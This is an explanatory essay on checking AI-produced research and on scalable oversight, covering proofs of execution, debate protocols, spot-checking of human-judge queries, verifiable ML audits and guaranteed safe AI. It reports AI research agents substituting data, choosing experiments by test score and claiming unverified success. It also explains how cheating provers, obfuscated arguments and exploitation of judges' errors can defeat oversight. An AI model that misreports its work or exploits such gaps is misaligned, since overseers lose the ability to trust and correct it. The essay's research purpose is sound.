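Neither system peeked at the test data. But four of the runs with substituted data reported accuracies of 97 to 100 percent, which should have been impossible on the data supplied, and the papers didn't always disclose the substitution. A proof of execution would have exposed the substitution if the specification had included a commitment to the supplied dataset, but it would not have exposed the preference for easy benchmarks. Selection after the fact, the error in the twenty-recipe example, was built into these systems because the component that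 chose between experiments had access to the test scores.

The last two columns of the table show how well an AI auditor detected the faults. Half of the projects had the fault being checked, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The auditor was right 51 percent of the time overall when it saw only the paper, and 74 percent when it also had the logs and code. Even with these, it raised false alarms about 30 percent of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Luo and colleagues also inserted some of the faults by hand, and these may be easier to spot than natural ones.

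*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports a similar benefit from good records. Its developers had AI auditors check 50 claims from each of three research systems, and the auditors were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's detailed history than with the other two systems' records. An auditor also needs to know that the logs are genuine, which certification can show, and that they are complete. To keep its records complete, *RIDAR* (2026) uses a ledger of the goal, constraints and results of every run, including failed and unfinished ones.

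Verifying execution would by itself catch some cruder problems. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had been verified. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes numbers that no experiment produced from real numbers that a paper attributes to the wrong run or metric. A proof that ties each score to a particular model, benchmark and settings would expose both.

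Luo and colleagues tested systems built on models from 2025, and newer agents may be more scrupulous. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that a reading of all the code and model calls from two projects found no misrepresented experiments. To the researchers' surprise, the agents began with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Some collaborators thought the agents had settled on a negative result too early. A proof that every experiment ran correctly wouldn't resolve that disagreement, which is about the experiments the agents didn't try.

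AI companies already delegate a lot of this work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success also depends on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 75 percent failure rate on complex coding for inference (running a finished model). OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement, which is needed to choose a good design.

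### Three ways of judging research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a definite measurement improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics here because its methods of checking are strong. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting, people can only think and argue about the work, because they have to evaluate it before any experiment or proof can settle the matter. Einstein's theory of relativity took a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

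A proof of execution is most useful for work that aims to improve a metric, because it can establish the metric's value. In normal science it can establish that the data came from the declared experiment, but that is only part of what people need to know. In the insecure-code experiments, for example, the conclusion depended on someone thinking to include the educational control, and later findings about that control changed the interpretation without casting doubt on any of the original runs.

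Conceptual research often involves no computation to verify. Carlsmith's examples include overall strategies for AI safety and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A proof could confirm the test results cited in a safety case, but not the inference from those tests to how a more capable model will behave. Mistakes in conceptual research may also do more harm. A developer can retry a training run ruined by bad research judgement, but a mistake in a safety case might allow a catastrophe.

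A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *can we safely automate alignment research* objects that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. That seems right, even for number-go-up work, since deciding that a benchmark measures honesty is a conceptual step. Carlsmith can reply that his categories depend on how people check research, not on the thinking it requires, and that an experiment can expose a bad concept, though someone still has to suspect the concept and design the experiment.

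### Shared baselines and a record of use

Still, many disputes in machine learning are about numbers, and certified runs could settle a good share of them. Liu and Sharma argue that inconsistent baselines, unequal comparisons and undeclared changes to training have made real progress hard to see. A baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat. Researchers can tune it badly and so make a new recipe look good without lying. On a shared leaderboard of certified runs, a critic who suspects this can tune the old method properly and submit the result under the same rules.

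The leaderboard partly solves the problem of runs that nobody made, because it gives rivals a reason to make them. If many capable people try to beat a recipe with the same data and computing power and all fail, their failure is good evidence that the recipe is a strong choice for that benchmark. The measured lead of the top entry among hundreds will still be partly luck unless someone reruns it.

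People can also have good grounds for trusting a design that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Carlsmith thinks that studying a model's behaviour can provide very strong evidence even without much insight into its internal workings, provided that the model isn't trying to mislead its testers. If a model fails independently with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance of n uses without a failure is

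(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent trial fails with probability p = 0.001, the chance of n = 3,000 successes in a row is about 5 percent, so a run of 3,000 successes is fairly strong evidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

Proofs of execution make such a record more informative. If a company quietly changes its model every month, the 3,000 successes come from several models. Proofs that the same committed weights produced every answer would let users count all the successes towards one model. But the estimate applies only to uses like those 3,000, and a model that would misbehave only given a better opportunity could have the same record.

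## When the specification depends on human judgement

Few lawyers could write a definition of a good contract, but most can say whether a particular clause is acceptable. One reply to the thesis is therefore that people could make "a careful human would approve" the specification, and an AI system could then prove that its output meets that specification. The specification would be a program that queries a person at certain steps and uses the answers.

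Theorists model the person as an oracle, a source of answers that every party can query but nobody can inspect. A laboratory test or a database can also be an oracle. If O is the oracle and Cᴼ is a program that can query it, the prover's claim becomes

y = Cᴼ(x).

This resembles the claim y = C(x) from earlier sections, but a theorem about ordinary programs carries over only if it relativises, meaning it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The main theorems about interactive proofs, including IP = PSPACE, don't relativise.

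### Questions that no judge can answer

In sum-check, the verifier finishes by computing a polynomial at a random point, such as g(2, 3, 6) in the earlier example. This works for a logical formula because "a and b" becomes ab, which anyone can calculate for a = 2 and b = 3. But if the formula includes a question to a lawyer about a clause written as a string of bits, the verifier would need the lawyer's opinion of a nonexistent clause whose first bit is 2.

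The verifier could try to extend the lawyer's answers by calculation. If the question were a single bit, and the lawyer answered 1 for bit 0 and 0 for bit 1, the line 1 − x would pass through both answers and equal −1 at x = 2. But for a question with n bits, the corresponding polynomial depends on all 2ⁿ answers. For a clause of only 100 bits, about a dozen letters, the verifier would need more than 10³⁰ answers from the lawyer.

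Cleverer methods fail too, at least for some oracles. A random oracle answers each possible question with an independent coin flip. Its answers can be arranged in a table of zeros and ones with 2ᵐ rows and m columns, and a prover might claim that no row is all zeros. A computer can check this with little memory by going through the rows one at a time, so the question is in PSPACE relative to the oracle. About 37 percent of such tables have no all-zero row, and in those cases an honest prover would have to be able to convince the verifier. Changing one randomly chosen row to zeros makes the claim false, but a cheating prover can still send the same messages as before. With m = 60 there are about 10¹⁸ rows, so a verifier that asks a million questions has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of looking at the changed row, and it accepts if it doesn't. Richard Chang and colleagues published a proof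 in 1994 that IP and PSPACE differ relative to a random oracle with probability 1.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports that the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argued in 2025 that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. This is because people can answer questions, but nobody has a description of a person as a circuit, let alone one that accepts a 2 in place of a bit. The team means the requirement as a rule of thumb. It doesn't define exactly what counts as a non-relativising result, and it would welcome exceptions, because non-relativising methods are often stronger. The rule applies only where checking depends on something like a human judge, and a method that satisfies it may still be useless for other reasons.

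One way around the rule is to replace the lawyer with a reward model that predicts the lawyer's answers. A reward model is an explicit computation, so the polynomial methods work on it. But the specification then requires only predicted approval, which is a proxy for the lawyer's actual approval.

### When every answer counts

Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a lawyer would accept every one. An AI system claims the lawyer would, but one clause is bad. A verifier that submits 100 random clauses to the lawyer has a 1 percent chance of finding the bad one. For a 90 percent chance, it has to submit 9,000, which is nearly as much work as checking the whole contract.

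*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proved that no proof system can avoid this problem for all computations. (ROM stands for "random oracle model".) If a computation asks a random oracle t questions, the number that the verifier has to ask can't, in general, grow more slowly than t. In the proof, a cheating prover runs the honest prover's program but reverses the oracle's answer to one question that decides the result. Unless the verifier happens to ask that question itself, everything it sees is the same as if the oracle had really given the reversed answer. This remains true with more rounds of interaction and when the cheater has limited computing power, so ordinary cryptography can't solve the problem by itself.

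The theorem still leaves room for efficient checking with some oracles. Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any point, one query is enough. A lawyer's opinions are surely more regular than coin flips, but whether that regularity would help is an open question. The other ways around the theorem make assumptions about the provers, the computation or the people who answer the queries.

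### Adding an opponent

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides who has won. An opponent that knows which clause of the contract is bad can point to it, so the lawyer has to read only that clause. Irving and his co-authors showed that, with optimal play, debate can settle every question in PSPACE. This result relativises. Any PSPACE question can be turned into a game in which two players take turns. After one play of the game, the judge has to assess only the final position, and nobody has to evaluate a polynomial.

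Their theorem gave both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater does only slightly more work than it would take to solve the problem. The simplest one has three steps:

1. Debater A writes out the whole computation, including its predictions of what the judge would say.
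2. Debater B points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step, asking the judge at most one question.

The amount of real human judgement stays the same however long the computation is, because the debaters only predict the other answers.

Human judges often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for random answers. In their example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. A might predict that three-quarters of raters would find such a flaw in one study. If B disputes this, the verifier asks a sample of raters, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

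The number of answers the verifier needs depends on how sensitive the final result is. If shifting the probabilities of the judge's answers by at most δ shifts the probability of the final result by less than Kδ, the verifier needs a number of answers proportional to K². This saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. For the contract, K is far too large. If the lawyer's chance of accepting each clause falls from 1 to 0.9999, the chance that all 10,000 pass falls from 1 to 0.37, so K is at least 6,300, while the square root of 10,000 is 100.

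Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to settle one dispute, because the verifier has to detect errors of a sixth of a percentage point. So "a constant number of judgements" describes how the number scales, and a practical version would need a much smaller constant.

Debate also needs one debater to argue for the truth and to be about as capable as the other. Chen and colleagues doubt this is realistic. People most need oversight when they don't know whether they can trust any of their AI systems, and two copies of an untrustworthy model might both mislead the judge. The usual reply is that training rewards a debater only for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's lies. This incentive works if lies are easier to refute than to tell.

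A debater can make an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose debater A claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime. A divides the possible factors into a million ranges and asserts, for each one, that it contains no factor. Debater B runs a quick test and learns that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the million assertions is false. But to identify a false one, B would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. If the rules require B to name a false step, A will probably win. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how such arguments defeat protocols that save time by splitting a problem into parts and examining only one of them.

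The same post suggests letting B test A on related problems whose answers B already knows. Here, B could multiply two large primes and ask A which range contains a factor of the product. If A can't tell, its claims about the original number give B no evidence. This approach works for only some kinds of problem.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes another remedy, prover–estimator debate. One debater breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other assigns each claim a probability, so it can express doubt without finding the flaw. In the example, B could give each range a 99.9999 percent chance of containing no factor. If the claims were independent, the chance that all million hold would be only 37 percent. But the method assumes stability, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion. In the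 example, a change of one in a million per claim is enough to change it. The protocol gives no answer to unstable questions, which is safe but not very useful. Buhl and colleagues don't know how many of the questions that matter are stable.

### Results that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues do without the opponent and restrict the computation instead. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a report has 10,000 citations, and the specification is that a human reader would find at least 95 percent of them accurate. If the true figure is 90 percent, a prover has to misreport at least 500 answers, or 5 percent, to make the report pass. Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol for such cases works like this:

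1. The prover runs the whole computation and commits to the list of all the questions and answers.
2. It proves, with Kilian's method, that the program gives the claimed result when it receives those answers.
3. The verifier opens entries at random, puts the same questions to the judge and compares the answers.

As with replayed training updates, the chance that q random checks all miss a fraction ε of false answers is about (1 − ε)^q. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, so a cheating prover escapes detection with a probability of at most about 14 percent. If 1 percent of the answers are false, that is 200 checks, and using 300 would lower the probability to about 5 percent. The number of checks doesn't depend on how many questions the computation asks. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's running time then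 grows with the size of the computation. This version also needs more checks when some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

They consider robustness a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers doesn't mean much. For tasks that aren't robust, they suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This wouldn't solve the problem for the contract. Even with 101 lawyers reading every clause, a prover can hide one bad clause by misreporting 51 of about a million answers. That is 0.005 percent, so 2/ε is about 40,000 checks, four times the number of clauses. Majority votes protect against careless lawyers, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its lies on one clause. It is still an open question which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough.

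*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more efficient protocol for robust computations when the verifier controls the machine running the prover. The verifier saves the AI model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. Restoring the state removes any memory of the earlier question, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. Rewinding replaces the cryptographic commitment. The honest prover's work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the computation. After a one-time preparation, the verifier's work depends mainly on input and output length and on 1/ε.

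In the experiment, the judge was a small program that recognises handwritten digits from six pixels. The verifier used a median of about 76 of the judge's answers to check computations that used up to 67 million, with at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of accepting a false result. By the formula above, 76 checks are enough for that bound only if a false result requires about 30 percent of the answers to be wrong. If it required only 1 percent, the verifier would need about 2,760 checks. The verifier saved time only on computations that used more than about seven million answers.

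Rewinding fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset, such as an outside file. It therefore suits a developer checking its own model in a sealed environment better than a customer using someone else's model over the internet.

### Signed answers and private data

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a third approach, in which the oracle digitally signs each question together with its answer. Anyone can check a signature with the oracle's public key, but forging one requires its secret key. The prover shows that it has a complete record of the computation with a valid signature on every answer. Checking signatures is an ordinary computation, so existing proof systems can handle it, and the verifier doesn't have to query the oracle. The verifier needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. The approach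 works even for the contract, because the prover can't change even one answer.

The verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret. When the oracle is a person, that person also has to answer every question. The lawyer has to read and sign off on all 10,000 clauses, because a prediction of the lawyer's answer carries no signature. In debate and in spot-checking, the prover can predict most of the answers, and people have to supply only a few. Signatures let many others rely on a judgement once someone has made it, but they don't reduce the amount of human judgement needed, which is the aim of most of this research. They are better suited to a laboratory or a database that can easily answer many questions.

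Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. In one of their examples, an AI system drafts an assessment of whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and a doctor judges the medical records behind it. The employer wants to know that the conclusion is sound but shouldn't see the records. Zero-knowledge proofs can provide this assurance for ordinary computations. Chiesa and colleagues prove that such proofs can't do so for every computation with an oracle, even if the verifier may run for longer than the computation itself.

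Their proof uses the same kind of table of random zeros and ones. The secret is now the label of an all-zero row, which they compare to the structure of a drug molecule that passes every test. A cheating prover can pick any label and claim its row is all zeros. The verifier can catch this only by looking up the row in the real table, which requires knowing the secret label. An opposing debater doesn't help, because it either learns the secret and could reveal it, or doesn't learn it and can't check the row either.

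Signatures make private checking possible again, because the verifier can confirm that an answer is genuine without seeing the question. The employer then learns only the conclusion. But the signer still sees every question, so the doctor has to see the records and the laboratory has to test the actual molecule.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, extended both approaches to proofs that an AI system can update as it works, without exchanging messages with the verifier. If the answers are signed, anyone can check the proof. For robust computations without signatures, the verifier in their scheme needs a secret key, which hides which answers it will check. They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, a fixed public checking procedure can't work with only a few questions, even when the computation is a simple majority vote.

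### When the judge is wrong

All these protocols treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. If lawyers regularly approve a kind of harmful clause, the AI system can give a valid proof that they would approve a contract containing one, and the contract will still be harmful. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* mentions Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed them didn't notice. An opponent who pointed to those phrases might have stopped him, but only if the legislators had then understood the danger.

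Occasional mistakes are less of a problem. If a result still holds when 5 percent of the answers are wrong, and people are wrong 3 percent of the time, that leaves 2 percent for the prover's lies. ε then falls from 5 percent to 2 percent, and the number of checks, 2/ε, rises from 40 to 100. But this assumes that nobody exploits the mistakes. If people are wrong about 1 percent of ordinary questions, an AI system that learns to recognise those questions could steer every debate towards them.

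Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, examine this problem as part of a safety case. Their imagined system is an AI agent that does AI research in a sealed data centre, after training by debate. They compare debate with a procedure, M, that would lay out every possible argument and counterargument and consult a human judge at the end of every branch. M would be far too expensive to run. Debate is supposed to reach nearly the same conclusions by following a single branch, and the safety case then has to show that M's conclusions are true. The whole argument depends on several assumptions:

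- Training has taught the debaters to play nearly as well as they can, and neither is deliberately avoiding good strategies so that training won't reinforce them.
- Obfuscated arguments don't win.
- The conclusions are stable under small changes in the probabilities.
- People's answers reliably favour the truth, and the AI model that stands in for them during training imitates them accurately.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
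- The system can't do serious damage with only a few errors.

They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case of this kind, and they expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. They propose testing judges in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, though people who judge mathematics well may judge other things badly. They would also give judges better tools, look for the right number and type of judges, and keep to technical questions that don't involve value judgements.

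Another of their suggestions is to let debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong. In one version, the opponent may overturn the judge's answers to a small share of questions, say 1 percent. A claim then wins only if its argument holds up no matter which answers the opponent overturns, so nobody has to know in advance where the judge's mistakes are. But the opponent could always defeat the 10,000-clause contract by overturning one approval, so this protection also works only for robust conclusions.

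It's also unclear which questions the 1 percent should be a share of. People may be right about 99 percent of the questions they normally meet and much less reliable on the strange ones that skilled debaters raise. Their reliability on those questions is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answers. A large team of experts could spend much longer on a sample and see how often they disagree with the judges, though this would miss any mistakes that both groups make.

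### Tasks that nobody can describe

The verifier has to know which questions the program asks and how it combines the answers, even when a person provides them. In the caffeine example, the researcher wrote the instructions, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a researcher who asks only whether caffeine improves learning. The AI system then proposes a plan and justifies it step by step, and the program becomes "check that every step of the justification is clearly correct, then carry out the plan". The researcher doesn't have to know how to do the task but must be able to recognise a good argument for a way of doing it.

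That covers a lot of tasks, provided that such an argument exists and isn't too long. An AI system might reach an answer through heuristics learned from an enormous amount of training data, with no argument that people could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* replies that human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so under a standard assumption one can simulate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can still be far too much. If the version people can check takes the square of the AI system's number of steps, a million steps become a trillion.

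Chen and colleagues list an open problem in which the verifier has no description of the computation. Someone who wants an honest model may be in this position. They can ask people whether a particular answer is honest, but they can't list the questions that would together establish that the model is honest. Until they can, "a careful human would approve" is an incomplete specification, because it leaves open what the human would examine, for how long and with what help.

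## How far "right" can be turned into something checkable

A hospital that pays a company to train a diagnostic model cares more about whether the model is accurate than whether the company ran the promised program. Accuracy is a fact about the model and the patients, and a prover can sometimes prove such facts. This suggests the best reply to the thesis so far, which is that much of what people mean by the "right" model may be a statement that a weak verifier can check.

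### A rule close to the best in its class

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) proposed checking the result, whatever process produced it. The paper calls this PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", a standard mathematical account of learning from examples.

The verifier can draw random examples with their correct labels from a source D, but not enough of them to learn a good rule alone. The prover has more data and proposes a rule h. Write L(h) for the probability that h mislabels a new example from D, and L(H) for the lowest error that rules in some chosen class H can achieve. The rule counts as good if

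L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε,

where ε is a small allowance for extra error and α, which is at least 1, allows a multiple of the best error. Completeness means that with an honest prover, the verifier accepts a good rule with probability at least 1 − δ. Soundness means that whatever the prover does, the verifier either rejects or ends up with a good rule, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

If some rule in H makes no mistakes, the verifier only has to check that h errs rarely on a modest sample. Usually every rule makes mistakes, and then an error of 15 percent could be close to the best in H or far from it. The proofs of a stated loss described earlier would establish only the 15 percent figure. The verifier also needs evidence that no other rule in H does much better, including rules nobody has tried.

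For a simple class, that evidence can be very short. Suppose each rule predicts that a patient will respond to a drug if the level of some protein is at least t, with a different rule for each t. The company proposes t = 50, which errs on 16 percent of patients. It also claims that 15 percent of patients have levels below 40 and respond, and that another 15 percent have levels of 40 or more and don't respond, nearly all of them between 40 and 50. Every rule errs on at least 15 percent of patients, because it gets the whole first group wrong if t is 40 or above and the whole second group wrong if t is below 40. The company's rule gets the first group wrong but most of the second group right, and its error rate is within one point of the best possible. The hospital only has to estimate the rule's error rate and the sizes of the two groups from its own patients. With 1,000 patients, each of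 these three estimates has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

Checking a rule takes less data than learning it when there are many thresholds, say one for each of d types of patient. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the verifier then needs roughly on the order of √d examples, while learning the rule takes a number proportional to d. For d = 10,000, the verifier needs about 100 times fewer examples, ignoring constants. But their guarantee has α = 2, so if the best rule errs on 15 percent of patients, one that errs on 30 percent could pass. They also constructed a class of rules for which checking takes about as many examples as learning.

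Later work removed the factor of 2 for some classes. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) also shows that the verifier needs at least about √d/ε² examples for any class, where d is now the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many patterns the rules in a class can fit. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) achieves that minimum for rules that answer "yes" when a number falls in any of k intervals. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) studies rules that depend on only k of n yes-or-no features. If all combinations of features are equally common, the verifier needs about 2ᵏ examples, however large n is.

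All of this still assumes that the hospital's examples resemble the patients it will treat. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, make that assumption easier to satisfy, because each user can check a published model against their own data. Many learning algorithms in effect compute a series of k statistics from the data, and the choice of each statistic may depend on earlier results. In the basic version, the company publishes these results along with the model. A hospital reruns the algorithm using the published results and checks all of them at once against data from its own patients. If they pass, the model is very probably valid for those patients, even if the company's patients were different. The number of patients the hospital needs grows as log k, whereas the number needed for learning grows roughly as √k. The hospital saves data but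 not computing time, since it has to run the algorithm again.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) applies PAC verification to claims about which training data influenced a model's behaviour. The prover does most of the evaluations and the verifier repeats only a random few, so the verifier's work falls from about 1/ε³ evaluations to about 1/ε².

PAC verification is an exception to the claim that a proof can't compare a design with alternatives nobody has run. For example, the drug certificate covers every possible threshold. But the hospital still has to choose the class of rules and decide what counts as an error. The best rule in a poor class may be useless, and L(h) gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm unless someone changes it. The classes with proven savings are also much simpler than a large neural network.

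### Audits of a model that nobody may see

A copyright holder may want to know whether a company trained on their pictures, and the company may refuse to show its data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system for such cases. The trainer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Later, a user sends an audit program F. The trainer runs F on the committed data and weights, publishes the answer and proves that it is correct. Outsiders learn the answer and the model's architecture, but not the data or weights.

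A copyright audit of a dataset of 1,020 flower photographs cost $108, about 10 cents per picture. For a film recommender, checking whether the system was suppressing an item cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 and trained the recommender twice to see what a change to its inputs or settings would do. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. The comparison makes their audits look a little too cheap, because these models are tiny and the cost of proving training rises steeply with size.

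Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, prove that a model treats two groups of people fairly. One of the conditions they offer is demographic parity,

|P(yes | group A) − P(yes | group B)| ≤ θ,

where θ is a public threshold. The system checks this on a calibration dataset and again on real customers' queries, so a company can't pass with one model and serve another. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, the customer-facing part takes 0.23 seconds per query and the later audit takes 9.7 seconds per query on average. An earlier system kept customers waiting about four minutes for an answer from a network with 130 parameters. *FairZK* (2025) reports proofs 96 to 321 times faster than OATH's in some of its comparisons.

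OATH offers four definitions of fairness, and a model can pass one while failing another. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. A model with perfect foresight lends to exactly those 90 people. Its approval rates differ by 30 points, so it fails demographic parity with θ = 0.1, but it passes equality of opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would repay. A model that approves 45 people in each group passes demographic parity, but it has to turn down at least 15 of the 60 applicants in group A who would repay. If it chooses as well as possible, it approves 75 percent of the applicants who would repay in group A and all of them in group B. Each model could come with a valid proof that it is fair, under a different definition.

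Someone has to pick the definition and θ, just as someone has to decide how similar two pictures must be to count as copies. ZkAudit lets the user propose F, but the company can decline to run it, and would if F printed the training data. A regulator could require an answer. The regulator would then be choosing the property, but people could at least see and dispute that choice. As Chiesa and colleagues note, both systems work because the audit is an ordinary computation, so a property that depends on human judges needs the other methods described earlier.

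The audit data matter as much as the property being checked. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model with a valid proof of over 99 percent accuracy on known audit data can score below 30 percent on fresh data from the same source. They recommend test data that are independent of the model and its training set.

### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

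Fairness in OATH's sense concerns a model's decisions. Whether an AI system causes harm depends on what happens after it acts, so a proof of safety needs a description of the world. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research programme based on such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes. A verifier then produces a proof or a quantitative bound, such as

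P(harm, according to the world model) ≤ p.

The world model doesn't have to be complete. Where feasible it should over-approximate, meaning that it allows everything relevant that could really happen, even if it also allows things that couldn't. Take a warehouse robot that brakes from speed v on a floor with friction μ. It stops after

v²/(2μg),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the world model allows any friction from 0.3 to 0.8, a verifier can prove that a robot moving at 5 metres per second always stops within 4.3 metres. Nobody has to know the exact friction.

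If water freezes on the floor and friction falls to 0.1, the robot slides about 13 metres. The proof is still valid, but the engineers left ice out of the world model, much as the designers at Thule left out the moon. Widening the range to include friction as low as 0.05 would make the guarantee more believable, but the robot would be less useful because it would have to slow to about 2 metres per second to stop within 4.3 metres.

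That may be acceptable for a robot, but critics doubt that anything similar is possible for an AI system that talks to people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a supporter, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive criticisms it addresses. A critic who replied to the post asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which may be the hardest question for the programme.

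A world model that allowed any reaction to any sentence would allow every disaster, so no chatbot could pass verification. A narrower model might leave out a reaction that leads to disaster. Another commenter on the post called it "risible" to think that useful over-approximations are feasible.

Supporters reply that the level of detail can depend on where people use the system, and that they don't promise perfection. Agustin_Martinez_Suñe points out that the safety specification may involve probabilities and needn't demand a failure rate of zero. That answers the charge of overclaiming, but it doesn't help much with the world model, because the verifier calculates p inside it. If q is the chance that something happens that the world model doesn't allow, then all one can say about the real world is

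P(harm) ≤ p + q.

When q is 1 percent, lowering p from one in a million to one in a billion makes almost no difference. Reducing q is more useful, for example by fitting the robot with a sensor that stops it when the floor gets slippery.

Another reply is to learn the world model from data and measure how wrong it is. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that agents keep refining and that a verifier can analyse, and cites early work in which researchers could measure the error. This helps if the measurements cover the situations the agent will get itself into. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate prediction alone doesn't make a world model safe, since errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)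 includes guaranteed safety among its research areas but says formal world models "remain challenging to construct".

The programme's main test so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million effort by ARIA, a British government research funder. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the effort set out in 2024 to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to invest in specialised AI systems because general models were improving faster than it had expected, and turned to building a broader set of tools for those models to use (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes fleets of AI agents that model and verify critical software and physical systems. These systems are a sensible place to try the approach because engineers already have good models of many of them, but trying it there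 won't show whether anyone can write a world model that includes human psychology.

### Making the inner specifications drop out

A longer specification usually gives people more chances to make a mistake. The 2026 essay *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* argues that verifying more of a system can still leave people with less to read.

A program depends on a compiler, which translates it into machine instructions, and on a processor, which carries them out. Engineers can verify each part separately, but each proof relies on a specification of the neighbouring part. The definition of a popular programming language can be as long as a book, and two teams may read it differently. Suppose a program tries to read the 101st item in a list of 100. The programmers may have assumed they would get a harmless default value, while the compiler team treated the attempt as an error after which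 anything may happen. The compiler could then delete a safety check, and each team's proof would still be valid under its own reading.

End-to-end verification joins the proofs. Let S be the specification of the programming language. One proof shows that the program does what its users want if the language behaves as S describes. Another shows that the compiler and processor make the language behave as S describes. Together they establish

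the program, running on this processor, does what its users want,

and S no longer appears. If S had promised too much, the proof about the compiler and processor would have failed. If it had promised too little, the proof about the program would have failed. S may still contain mistakes, but none that affect this theorem, so an auditor doesn't have to read it. People need to trust only the specification at the top, which describes what the users want, and the one at the bottom, which describes the hardware.

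This works for small systems. The essay's author and colleagues verified all the digital parts of an internet-connected lightbulb, including the processor. They also verified the software of a garage-door opener whose cryptographic protocol lets only the holder of a private key operate the door. The theorem would still hold if a thief had stolen the key. The essay acknowledges that top-level specifications will remain a challenge.

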